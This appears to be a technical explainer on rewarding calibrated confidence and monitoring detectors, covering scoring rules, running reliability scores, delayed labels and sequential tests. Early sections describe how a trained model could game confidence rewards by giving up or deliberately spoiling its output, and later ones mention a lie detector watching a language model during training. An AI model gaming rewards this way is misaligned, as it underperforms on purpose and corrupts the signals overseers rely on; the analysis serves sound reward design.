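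In some applications, a developer wants the model to give up when its chances are poor. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting constants from a safe reward so that best effort is optimal only above a chosen threshold. However, their threshold marks where the honest reward is lowest, and giving up can still beat an honest attempt above it. With the normal Brier reward and a threshold of 0.25, for example, giving up completely beats an honest attempt at any chance below 0.5. To put the limit at 0.25, the developer can subtract 0.25 from the reward for right answers and nothing from the reward for wrong ones. The honest reward is then *q*² − 0.25*q*, which is negative below 0.25 and positive above it.

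Another way to avoid sabotage is to train only the model's stated confidence and not its answers, as *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does. The model writes its answer first, then states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The loss multiplies the model's probability for each number by the Brier penalty for stating that number, then adds up the results. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right. On HotpotQA, training with this loss reduced ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

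### From overconfidence towards underconfidence

Among the rewards that pass all three conditions, the steepness of the penalty still affects which way a model errs. Tan and colleagues arranged eight of them in a sequence from correctness alone to the Brier-log hybrid. Between these ends are the ordinary Brier penalty and two families with an adjustable constant *k*. The "Overconfidence-*k*" rewards penalize exaggeration less than understatement, and the "Underconfidence-*k*" rewards do the opposite. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, misreporting reduces the expected reward by these amounts:

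| Reward | Reporting 0.9 | Reporting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Every reward scheme except correctness alone gives the highest expected reward for an honest report of 0.7, so the asymmetry matters only when a model misjudges its chances of being correct.

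The experimental results mostly followed this order. Models trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, those trained with Overconfidence-1000 were slightly less so, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy tended to shrink as the penalty got steeper. This held across three small models, with one exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to answers in an invalid format. The models trained with the steepest penalties were underconfident mainly relative to the others, though. On BigMath, the models trained with the Brier penalty and with the hybrid were both well calibrated. A steeper penalty therefore seems to counteract the overconfidence that reinforcement learning produces, but it has not been shown to make a model strongly underconfident.

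### Detectors that can only say yes or no

A detector with two fixed verdicts has much less room for sabotage, because reliably choosing the wrong verdict requires identifying the right one. Suppose a payment has a 60% chance of being fraudulent. The verdict "fraudulent" at 0.6 and the verdict "harmless" at 0.4 have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.24. Any reward for correctness then favours "fraudulent", by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, whatever the weight on the Brier penalty. The log score also gives the two verdicts equal expected penalties. With ten classes, this protection disappears. Suppose the likeliest class has a chance of 0.30 and the least likely 0.01, and the detector reports the chosen class's actual chance as its confidence. A reward with a doubled Brier term then favours the least likely class, averaging −0.01 for that choice and −0.12 for the likeliest.

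A language model used as a two-class detector can usually write something other than its two verdicts, such as "unclear". If the grader counts this as an error, the model can report a confidence of 0 and avoid the penalty. Doubling the Brier term is only just harmless, because the likelier of two verdicts always has at least a 0.5 chance of being right. At ten times the normal weight, giving up has a higher expected reward whenever that chance is below 0.9. Detector A would then do best by giving up on all 500 verdicts it now gives at 0.82 confidence, although 410 of them are right.

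Detectors that report several findings at once can also avoid a confidence penalty by making their output certainly wrong. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DICL-Qwen3VL*, trained a vision-language model to mark each person's clothing in images of indoor work sites and label it as workwear or not. Their reward combines an F1 score for the findings with a Brier penalty on the model's confidence that the whole output is exactly right, plus separate penalties for false alarms and misses. Suppose an image shows five people, and the model is sure of four labels but has a 50% chance of being right on the fifth. An honest confidence of 0.5 incurs a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the model adds a box that is certainly wrong, the whole output is certainly wrong, so a confidence of 0 incurs no Brier penalty, while the expected F1 falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. If the two terms have equal weight, the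 spoiled output gets a higher reward unless the penalty for the extra false alarm is at least 0.17. Nothing suggests that this detector learned to spoil its output, but the false-alarm penalty also helps discourage this way of avoiding the Brier penalty.

A detector that can choose its cases can avoid errors by declining the ones it might get wrong. If A could decline its 500 doubtful verdicts and the score covered only the rest, its Brier score would fall from 0.084 to 0.020 and its error rate from 10% to 2%, without any improvement in its judgement. The training target therefore has to include every case and assign an explicit score to declining one, as the grading scheme of Kalai and colleagues does. Where labels exist and the output is just a probability, training with cross-entropy on all the cases is simpler than using reinforcement learning.

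## Defining a running reliability score

A detector in use keeps giving verdicts while its cases, its labels and often the detector itself change. A running reliability score summarizes its recent verdicts and moves as new labels arrive. Computing it takes five steps:

1. Record the verdict and its confidence before anyone knows the label.
2. Obtain the label.
3. Compute the loss with a proper rule, such as the Brier or log score.
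4. Fold the loss into an average.
5. Compare the average with the loss of a simple reference.

### Recording the confidence before the label

The rule in the first step goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid. In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), he set out the prequential approach, whose name blends "predictive" and "sequential". A forecaster looks at all the earlier outcomes, forecasts the next one, and only then learns what happened. Dawid calls this condition "no peeping" in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*.

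The condition matters most for detectors that continue to learn during use. Suppose a school retrains its essay detector on last month's labelled essays and then runs the new version on the same essays. The new version may get nearly all of them right because it was trained on their labels. A prequential record avoids this problem because it keeps the confidences that the old version reported at the time. Cross-validation, the usual alternative, also avoids using a case to forecast itself, but it lets two cases each help to predict the other. *Prequential Analysis* points out that a prequential record rules this out too, because only earlier cases inform later forecasts.

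Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, add what they call the weak prequential principle: an assessment should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes actually observed. How the detector works internally and what it would have reported on other cases are irrelevant. Dawid described the prequential principle as "rather vague" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), but it places a concrete requirement on a detector's operator, who needs to keep a dated log of verdicts and confidences that nobody edits afterwards.

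Scoring verdicts in sequence preserves the incentive to report confidence honestly. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that a sum of proper losses over a sequence is itself proper, even when each forecast depends on earlier outcomes. The sum stays proper if each loss is multiplied by a fixed positive weight, so an average that gives recent verdicts more weight is also proper.

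### Three ways to average the losses

Let L_n be the loss on the *n*th scored verdict. The cumulative mean weights all verdicts equally:

$$M_n = M_{n-1} + \frac{L_n - M_{n-1}}{n}$$

As verdicts accumulate, the cumulative mean becomes less noisy but slower to respond to change. If a detector gets worse after 1,000 verdicts, the mean takes another 1,000 to reflect half of the change.

A sliding window averages only the last *W* losses. Each new loss enters as the oldest one leaves:

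$$S_n = S_{n-1} + \frac{L_n - L_{n-W}}{W}$$

The exponential average instead lets old losses fade gradually:

$$S_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,S_{\text{old}} + a\,L$$

Each loss enters the running average with weight *a*, and every later verdict multiplies that weight by 1 − *a*. Suppose *a* is 0.01 and detector A's average is at its usual Brier score of 0.0836. A wrong verdict at 0.98 confidence has a loss of 0.9604, so the average rises to 0.99 × 0.0836 + 0.01 × 0.9604 = 0.0924. Ten right verdicts in a row at 0.98 confidence would bring it back to about 0.0836.

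To find how much information the exponential average holds, add up its squared weights. If the losses are independent with variance σ², the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{k\ge 0} a^2(1-a)^{2k} = \sigma^2\,\frac{a}{2-a}$$

A plain mean of *n* losses has variance σ²/*n*, so the exponential average is as precise as a plain mean of (2 − *a*)/*a* verdicts, or 199 verdicts at *a* = 0.01. Prati and de Faria (2026) derive the same figure in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. They also show that the average takes ln 2/−ln(1 − *a*) verdicts to show half of a sudden change, which is 69 verdicts at the same *a*.

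| Average | Worth of information, in verdicts | Shows half of a sudden change after | Shows 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative mean, 1,000 verdicts old | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Sliding window, *W* = 199 | 199 | 100 | 180 |
| Exponential, *a* = 0.01 | 199 | 69 | 230 |

At the same noise level, the exponential average responds to a change sooner than the window does, but the old level takes longer to stop affecting it completely. It also needs only one stored number, while the window needs the last *W* losses. When a burst of errors drops out of the window, the score jumps even though nothing has happened to the detector that day.

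The exponential average needs a starting value, and with *a* = 0.01 that value still has 37% of the weight after 100 verdicts. Starting at zero and dividing the average by 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*, the total weight of the *n* losses so far, removes the starting value's influence.

### Comparing the average with a reference

An average loss of 0.0836 means little to most users. Dividing it by the loss of a detector that always reports 0.5 gives a more readable scale:

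$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{S}{S_{0.5}}$$

The reference loss is 0.25 under the Brier score and ln 2, or about 0.693, under the log score. A perfect detector has a reliability of 1, and one that does only as well as always reporting 0.5 has a reliability of 0. Reliability is negative if a detector is confidently wrong often enough to do worse than always reporting 0.5.

| Detector | Reliability, Brier | Reliability, log |
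|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Always reporting 0.5 incurs the same loss whatever the outcome. Reliability is therefore a linear function of the loss, and a detector still does best on average by reporting its true probability.

For rare events, this reference is much too easy to beat. The earlier payment detector, whose flags were wrong more often than right, has a reliability of 0.955. A program that gave every payment a 1% chance of fraud would score 0.96. The alternative is to use that program as the reference. Its Brier loss is π(1 − π) at a base rate π, and using it gives the earlier skill score, which is −0.14 for the payment detector.

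In a running score, the base-rate reference has a drawback. It moves when the base rate moves, even if the detector treats each kind of payment exactly as before. The payment detector's average Brier loss is 0.098 on frauds and 0.0104 on legitimate payments. If fraud rose from 1% to 5% of payments and these two averages stayed put, the results would be:

| Fraud rate | Detector's Brier score | Reliability against 0.5 | Reliability against the base rate |
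|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0113 | 0.955 | −0.14 |
| 5% | 0.0148 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The jump from −0.14 to 0.69 means that the detector's output is worth far more to the bank when fraud is common, not that the detector has improved. The operator can avoid this confusion by keeping the average loss for each true class and combining the two averages at a fixed base rate.

The base rate in the reference should also come only from earlier labels. If the operator computes it from the same window as the score, the reference uses labels that weren't available to the detector when it gave its verdicts.

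### How noisy the score is

The loss varies a great deal from one verdict to the next. For A, its standard deviation is 0.208 under the Brier score, much more than the 0.0128 that separates A's average from B's. If σ is the standard deviation and *d* the gap, then the gap equals two standard errors after

$$n = \frac{4\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

verdicts. The table uses A's variance, as for an operator who knows A's usual level and wonders whether the detector has slipped to B's.

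| | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of A's loss | 0.208 | 0.594 |
| Gap between B and A | 0.0128 | 0.0950 |
| Verdicts until the gap is two standard errors | about 1,060 | about 160 |
| Value of *a* that gives this much memory | 0.0019 | 0.012 |
| Verdicts until half of a change shows | about 370 | about 55 |

An exponential average with *a* = 0.01 is therefore too noisy to distinguish A from B under the Brier score. Its standard error is 0.015, which is larger than the gap between A and B. In reliability units, A's 0.67 has a margin of about 0.12 either way.

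Even 1,060 and 160 verdicts are too few to detect such a decline reliably. At those sizes, B's average score lies exactly on the two-standard-error line, so a detector that has declined to B's level will score above the line only about half the time. Detecting the decline nine times in ten would take about 3,250 verdicts under the Brier score and 600 under the log score.

The log score is faster because it penalizes errors at 0.98 confidence more heavily, relative to errors at 0.82, than the Brier score does. For every 1,000 verdicts, B makes 40 more errors than A at 0.98 and 40 fewer at 0.82. Under the Brier score, turning a right verdict into a wrong one adds 0.96 to the loss at 0.98 and 0.64 at 0.82, so the errors B avoids offset two thirds of the loss from its extra ones. Under the log score, the increases are 3.89 and 1.52, so the avoided errors offset only 39%.

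This advantage depends on a few cases. About 80 of the 160 verdicts are at 0.98, and on average A gets between one and two of them wrong, while B gets eight wrong. Four more errors at 0.98 would raise A's average log loss to B's level. If those four errors were actually mistakes in the labels, A would look unreliable under the log score just as quickly as if the errors were real.

The calculation also assumes that one loss doesn't help to predict the next. In practice errors often come in runs, for instance when a new fraud scheme appears. Prati and de Faria measured the effect on two classifiers trained once and then left unchanged, using an exponential average equivalent to 99 independent verdicts (*a* = 0.02). Runs of errors hardly mattered on airline delays, but on electricity-market records they multiplied the variance of the average error rate by 8.8, which reduced the equivalent to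 about 11 independent verdicts. Some of that increase may come from real change in the data, which Prati and de Faria did not separate from the runs. An operator should therefore estimate the noise from the detector's own record instead of trusting the formula.

### What to show beside the score

An operator can't tell from a single score why it changed. The most useful figure to report with it is the count of confident errors, next to the number expected if the confidences were right, which is the sum of 1 − *c* over the same verdicts. For 80 verdicts at 0.98, the expected number is 1.6. A would make five or more errors only about 2% of the time, and B about 91% of the time. The counted errors are also the cases that someone should review and perhaps relabel.

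Overconfidence while wrong, *o*, belongs beside the count because it covers errors at every level. A running version needs two exponential averages: one of the confidence on wrong verdicts, with zero for right ones, and one of the error rate. The first divided by the second is *o*. For a detector that errs on 10% of its verdicts, *a* = 0.01 leaves the equivalent of only about 20 errors behind the figure, so it's fairly rough. Over a longer record of 1,000 verdicts, the display would look like this:

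| | A | B | Expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, Brier | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Errors at 0.95 or above | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Overconfidence while wrong | 0.836 | 0.90 | 0.836 |

The last column uses the average of *c*(1 − *c*), the expected Brier loss of a calibrated detector given its confidences, as the reliability.

Flags and clearances need separate scores here too. The payment detector's overall reliability of 0.955 against the 0.5 reference combines a score of 0.99 for its clearances with −0.99 for its flags.

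Dawid and Vovk's treatment of calibration explains why this split is fair. They let an assessor pick any subsequence of cases, as long as the choice doesn't depend on outcomes still to come. If a detector's probabilities are right, its average confidence and its share of right verdicts should converge within that subsequence. The assessor can pick all flags, or all flags on essays by second-language writers, because both are known before the label. Picking all wrong verdicts isn't allowed, because it requires the label. The average confidence of the flags can therefore be compared directly with the share that are right, but *o* needs its own reference value.

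Splitting the record also leaves fewer verdicts in each part. An exponential average over flags alone with *a* = 0.01 is still equivalent to a window of 199 verdicts, but the payment detector takes about 10,000 payments to issue 199 flags. A split by true class can leave no cases to average. If 1% of payments are fraudulent and arrive independently, 14% of windows of 199 payments contain no fraud, and it takes a window of 299 to bring this below 5%. Prati and de Faria simulated events that arrive in bursts and make up about 8% of cases. They found that 58% of 60-case windows contained no events, while the formula for independent arrivals predicts less than 1%. When a window has no cases of a class, the display should show "no data" for that class. Common software libraries show a zero instead, which looks like a collapse in the score.

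### Labels that arrive late

A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when the customer complains. Until then, the system has to keep the verdict and its original confidence in a queue. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), which deals with detectors of rare classes, scores the prediction made when the case arrived, even if the detector has learned more since. Rescoring the case with the current version would let later learning influence the score, which the first step was meant to prevent.

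If the delay is unrelated to the verdict or the label, the score is out of date by the length of the delay. If one class gets its labels sooner, the score is also biased. For example, the bank might learn about harmless payments in days, because customers confirm them, and about frauds in weeks. Recent flags then look worse than they are because false alarms are identified first, and recent clearances look better than they are because misses are identified last. One remedy is to score payments only when they are old enough for nearly all labels in both classes to have arrived. This removes the bias but makes the score later.

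Prati and de Faria fill the gap by recording each new case with estimated class probabilities in place of its label. When the label arrives, they replace the estimate with the real outcome, at the weight the case would have by then. With *a* = 0.01, a label that arrives 300 verdicts late has only 5% of its original weight, so the correction is worth making only if delays are short compared with the score's memory.

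The estimate cannot be based on the detector's raw confidence. If all of B's labels are still pending and the operator trusts its confidences, a verdict at 0.98 has an expected Brier loss of 0.0196 and one at 0.82 has 0.1476. The average is 0.0836, which is A's score. It misses B's overconfidence because the calculation assumes that B's confidences are accurate. Prati and de Faria therefore first recalibrate the confidences on labels that have already arrived. From B's past labels, the operator would learn that B is right 90% of the time at both levels, and the expected loss would be 0.0964, B's true score.

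This works only if the pending cases resemble the labelled ones. In tests on real data, the correction recovered recall (the share of target cases that a detector finds) in some settings, but it only partly corrected precision (the share of flags that are right) and two other measures.

### Labels for only some cases

Often, most labels never arrive. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) notes that prequential evaluation still works, because one can compute the loss on only the labelled cases. This is harmless if cases are labelled at random, but usually the detector's verdict determines which cases get labelled.

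Suppose the bank investigates the 200 payments that its detector flags and never looks at the 9,800 it clears. The average Brier loss on the flags is 0.50, whether the detector missed 10 frauds or 1,000. A developer who tunes the detector on this record would learn to flag only the most blatant frauds, because missed frauds don't add to the loss. Lenders have the opposite problem. They can see which loans they should have refused but not which ones they should have granted, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

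Random audits correct this. The bank also checks some of the cleared payments, chosen by lot, and records each payment's probability *r* of being checked. It then divides each observed loss by that probability:

$$\hat S = \frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\frac{L_i}{r_i}$$

*N* is the total number of cases, labelled or not. A case appears in the sum with probability r_i and contributes L_i/r_i when it does, so its expected contribution is L_i. If the bank checks every flag and 5% of clearances, each checked clearance gets a weight of 20. On average the estimate equals the true Brier score of 0.0113. A plain average over the 690 labelled payments would give about 0.145, because flags make up 29% of labelled payments but only 2% of all payments.

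Auditing only a sample of clearances makes the score noisy. A 5% audit has a 60% chance of finding none of the ten missed frauds, and when it does find one, that payment counts twenty times. In an exponential average with *a* = 0.01, a single audited miss would lower the reliability against the 0.5 reference by about 0.77, so a score built on audits needs a much longer memory. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten misses, the bank would have to check about 26% of its clearances.

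The bank can do better by checking doubtful clearances more often than confident ones, say 20% of those with confidence below 0.90 and 2% of the rest. The formula allows any such scheme if the bank sets the checking probabilities before it knows the labels and every probability is above zero. Weighting cannot make up for a group of cases that nobody ever checks. The same limit applies to the estimates of Prati and de Faria, who use inverse weighting as a baseline for their own method.

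### Weighting several detectors by past loss

An operator with several detectors can use their running losses to decide how far to trust each one. The log score suits this purpose because of a link that Dawid spells out: a forecaster's cumulative log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to everything that happened. Bayes' rule then supplies the weights. If Λ_j is the cumulative log loss of detector *j* and all detectors start equal,

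$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\Lambda_j}}{\sum_k e^{-\Lambda_k}}$$

The combined probability of fraud is the weighted average of the detectors' probabilities, using these weights. After each label, the operator multiplies each weight by the probability that the detector gave to the true class, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

Suppose A and B judge the same cases, and B's loss averages 0.095 more per verdict. At that rate, the odds in favour of A reach 10 to 1 after 24 verdicts and about 100 to 1 after 48. The odds can also fall along the way. If both get a case wrong, A with 0.98 confidence and B with 0.82, the odds in favour of A shrink by a factor of 0.18/0.02 = 9.

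The combination can never do much worse than its best member. With *K* detectors, the probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence of labels is the average of theirs, and so at least 1/*K* of the best one's. Taking logarithms gives

$$\Lambda_{\text{mix}} \le \Lambda_{\text{best}} + \ln K$$

For two detectors, the extra loss totals at most 0.69, however many cases they judge. That is less than the log loss of one wrong verdict at 0.82 confidence.

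The guarantee compares the mixture with the detector that is best over the whole record, which may not be the best one now. After 1,000 verdicts, A leads B by 95 on the log scale. If the two then swapped performance, B would need another 1,000 verdicts to catch up. Fading the losses solves this, but the guarantee no longer holds. If the operator multiplies each cumulative loss by 0.99 before adding the new one, A's lead settles at 9.5, and B catches up 69 verdicts after a swap. The operator also needs to cap the confidences, because otherwise a detector that once gives the true class a probability of zero would keep a weight of zero permanently.

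Other proper losses can rank the detectors, and *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) notes that the prequential approach works with any loss function. But a cumulative Brier loss is not the logarithm of a probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how quickly the weights should respond to it. Under any loss, a single set of weights tends to settle on one detector. If A is better on essays by native speakers and B on essays by second-language writers, the operator gets more from both by keeping separate weights for the two groups.

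## Monitoring the score during training

The meaning of a worsening score depends on whether training changes the detector or the model it judges. If a developer is training the detector, each saved version gives different verdicts on the same cases. In other cases the detector stays fixed while the model changes, as when a lie detector checks a language model through months of reinforcement learning. A single running average can't distinguish the two situations.

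### Fixed cases and fresh cases

The score is easier to interpret when the developer measures it on two sets of labelled cases. One is a fixed set, which the developer collects once, keeps out of training and uses to test every version of the detector. The other is a fresh set, a random sample of recent cases labelled as they come in.

| Fixed set | Fresh samples | If the detector is in training | If only the judged model is in training |
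|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | no sign of a problem | no sign of a problem |
| stable | worse | recent cases differ from the old ones | the model's outputs have moved away from what the detector knows |
| worse | stable | the detector is losing old material, or recent cases have become easier | a fault in the software, or a probe whose inputs have changed |
| worse | worse | training has probably damaged the detector | the probe no longer fits the model, or there is a fault |

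A fixed detector that reads only text must score the same on the fixed set every time, so any change points to a fault. A probe reads the judged model's activations, and the same texts produce different activations in a newer version of the model, so the probe's score can fall even though its own weights haven't changed. The labels can go out of date too. A false statement that was a lie from the March version may be an honest mistake from the June version, if training has changed the model's knowledge.

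If scores get worse only on the fixed set during training, the developer can run an old version of the detector on the current fresh cases. If the old version does better on them than it did on the fresh cases used when it was current, the cases have probably become easier and are hiding a decline. Scores on the fixed set also become less reliable as developers reuse it to choose between versions. Someone who uses it to pick the best of 50 versions is partly selecting for luck, and needs another untouched set to measure how good the chosen version is.

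A score that the trained model can influence, for instance because it forms part of that model's reward, may stop measuring the detector.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved version of a network from some point in its training. Developers usually keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out cases, but the log loss can rise while the verdicts are still improving. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a 110-layer image classifier. Partway through training, its held-out log loss began to rise while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

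Their explanation is that training keeps raising a network's confidence after it has learned nearly all its training cases, which makes its errors on new cases more confident too. Here is an invented two-class detector that gives all its verdicts the same confidence at each checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Log score | Log score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 88% | 0.88 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
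| Later | 90% | 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.325 |

The earlier checkpoint has the better raw log score. But the later checkpoint's only problem is its confidence, which temperature scaling can correct, and it is the better of the two after scaling.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a method. It splits the loss into calibration error, which the best possible recalibration would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. (In Murphy's terms, refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution.) The later checkpoint has a calibration error of 0.145 and a refinement error of 0.325. In the paper's own example, an image classifier, the two errors were lowest at different times, and neither was at its minimum at the checkpoint with the lowest total loss.

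They also show why the two need not coincide. For a linear detector and two classes with normally distributed features, the direction of the detector's weights determines how well it separates the classes, and the length of the weights determines how confident it is. The detector is calibrated only when the length matches the quality of the direction, but training can improve the direction while making the weights too long. Temperature scaling corrects the length by dividing the weights by a constant, which leaves the direction unchanged.

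Berta and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a temperature after every pass through the training data and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss after scaling. They trained two kinds of image network ten times on each of three datasets. Checkpoints chosen this way generally had a lower test log loss than checkpoints chosen by raw loss, even when those were also temperature-scaled at the end. On 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases, the method helped on most, while choosing by accuracy often left a poor log loss even after scaling. On small or easy datasets, the results were too noisy to show clearly which method was best.

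A detector of rare things needs an offset as well as a temperature, since Berta and colleagues note that unbalanced classes require both, which makes the correction Platt scaling. The approach also assumes that someone will recalibrate the chosen version before use. If users will see the raw confidences instead, the raw loss is the right criterion for choosing a version, because it includes the miscalibration in those confidences. The flat-surcharge experiment illustrates the risk, since the networks that classified slightly better were less well calibrated.

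The 2017 finding doesn't apply equally to every later network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that in some newer network families, calibration declines slowly as the data shift, so the loss of accuracy probably matters more.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

The obvious way to monitor a version in use is to test every week whether its errors exceed what its confidences imply, and raise an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. Medical statisticians know this problem from clinical trials in which researchers inspect the data before the trial ends. The middle column, from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall risk when each test covers all the data so far. The last column gives the risk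 when each test covers a separate batch, which is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n tests.

| Number of tests | Growing record | Separate batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | practically 100% |

With unlimited tests, both reach 100%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, says that someone who checks calibration daily at the 5% level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year. That is right if each test uses only that day's cases, but if each test uses all the cases recorded so far, the risk in the table is between 37% and 53%.

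*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a year of forecasts. If she notices a strong bias after six months and tests then, her p-value is no longer valid, because the data determined when she tested. If she waits until the end of the year, her p-value is valid, but the test may miss the bias if it reverses in the second half and the two halves cancel.

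When the number of checks is known in advance, the operator can divide the 5% error probability among them. In simulations with 36 monthly checks, Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, found that intervals built this way were about as wide as those from a sequential method, which hold at every look. The case for a sequential method is strongest when monitoring has no planned end.

### Control charts

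Factories and hospitals have long used control charts for this kind of monitoring. A chart plots a summary, such as a monthly Brier score, between limits that mark its normal range, and a point outside them raises an alarm. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the purpose as separating ordinary variation from variation with a special cause that someone should find.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart detects small, persistent changes by adding up evidence over many cases. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the version that surgical teams use for outcomes such as deaths. For a detector's verdicts at 0.98 confidence, a CUSUM can compare the implied error rate of 2% with an error rate worth catching, say 10%. Each wrong verdict adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 to the sum, each right one adds ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085, and the sum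 never goes below zero.

The operator chooses the limit by balancing the average time to a false alarm against the average time to a real one. With a limit of ln 20, or about 3.0, detector A's calibrated verdicts at 0.98 would cause a false alarm after about 570 verdicts on average. Detector B, which is wrong on 10% of its verdicts at 0.98, would cause an alarm after about 31 on average. A higher limit lengthens both times, but a chart of this kind will eventually raise a false alarm at any limit.

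The choice of what to plot matters as much as the limit. Farran points out that many automatic drift detectors monitor the error rate, so they can miss a detector that becomes overconfident while its accuracy stays the same. If A turned into B overnight, its error rate would still be 10%, and such a drift detector would not flag the change.

### A test that stays valid at every look

A different construction limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. Start a running product *M* at 1 and choose a number *k* between 0 and 1 before seeing any labels. After each verdict, with confidence *c*, multiply:

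$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}} \times \begin{cases} 1-k+\dfrac{k}{1-c} & \text{if the verdict was wrong} \\[2mm] 1-k & \text{if it was right} \end{cases}$$

You can read *M* as the money of a sceptic who starts with 1 and bets a share *k* of what she has on each verdict being wrong. If the verdict is wrong, she receives 1/(1 − *c*) times her stake, where *c* is the detector's confidence. The bet is fair if that confidence is right. In the calibrated size ratio of Martin-Maroto and colleagues, an error also counts as 1/(1 − *c*) verdicts.

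If the detector is calibrated, the verdict is wrong with probability 1 − *c*, and the expected factor is

$$c\,(1-k) + (1-c)\Bigl(1-k+\frac{k}{1-c}\Bigr) = (1-k) + k = 1$$

So on average the sceptic neither gains nor loses, whatever the confidences are and however they vary. Now suppose she stops as soon as *M* reaches 20, or after *N* verdicts if it hasn't. Stopping early can't make a fair game profitable, so her expected money at that point is still 1. Her money is never negative, and it is at least 20 whenever she stopped because *M* got there. Therefore

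$$1 \;\ge\; 20 \times P(M \text{ reaches } 20 \text{ within } N \text{ verdicts})$$

and the probability is at most 1/20. Since *N* can be as large as you like, the chance that *M* ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. It lets the operator look after every verdict and stop at any moment.

The argument requires each confidence to be right given everything that came before, a stronger condition than being right on average. The verdicts don't have to be independent. The argument also covers an underconfident detector, since fewer errors than stated make the expected factor smaller than 1. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) proves the result for a general family of such bets on two-class forecasts, where each factor is the probability of the outcome under a rival forecast divided by its probability under the stated one. The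 product here is the case where the rival forecast's chance of error is (1 − c) + kc.

For B's verdicts at 0.98, the rival should put the chance of a wrong verdict at 10%, which makes *k* = 0.08/0.98, or about 0.08. Each wrong verdict then multiplies *M* by 5 and each right one by 0.918. The logarithms of these factors are the CUSUM steps, but unlike the CUSUM, *M* never resets.

B is wrong one time in ten, so the logarithm of *M* grows on average by

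$$0.1\ln 5 + 0.9\ln 0.918 = 0.084$$

per verdict. It has to reach ln 20 = 3.00, which takes roughly 36 verdicts. The true average is nearer 43, because *M* grows in jumps and usually passes 20 by some margin. The same jumps make the 5% limit cautious. For A's verdicts at 0.98, the chance of ever reaching 20 is really about 3%. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) recovers some of this lost power for monitors with a fixed end date by lowering the threshold and leaving the product alone.

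### Choosing the stake

Any *k* fixed beforehand keeps false alarms below 5%, but a bad choice can make the test nearly useless. This is the approximate number of verdicts at 0.98 until an alarm, for two true error rates (ignoring the overshoot):

| Stake *k* | True error rate 5% | True error rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.03 | 184 | 48 |
| 0.08 | about 6,600 | 36 |
| 0.30 | no reliable alarm | no reliable alarm |

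With *k* = 0.08, the test catches B quickly but has almost no power against a detector that is wrong 5% of the time at 0.98 confidence, two and a half times as often as it should be. A stake of 0.03 is a better choice for someone who doesn't know what to expect. The operator may also change *k* as the record grows, provided each stake depends only on earlier verdicts, as *Bet on Features* (2026) requires of its own bets. Or they can run several products with different stakes and average them, since the average of fair games is fair. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that the false-alarm guarantee comes from the mathematics, but power depends on the design, which usually requires simulating plausible cases first.

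How soon the alarm goes off also depends on which verdicts go into the product. B is underconfident at 0.82, and if its verdicts at both levels go into one product with *k* = 0.08, the alarm takes about 150 verdicts. With a separate product for the 0.98 level, it takes about 36 verdicts at that level, or 72 overall. An operator who wants one alarm for both levels can average the two products, which takes only about eight more verdicts at 0.98.

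With enough data, any of these tests will detect miscalibration too small to matter. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) suggests stating a tolerance and testing against that. If a 3% error rate at 0.98 is acceptable, 0.03 replaces 1 − c in the product. Catching B then takes about 57 verdicts with the best stake for that test.

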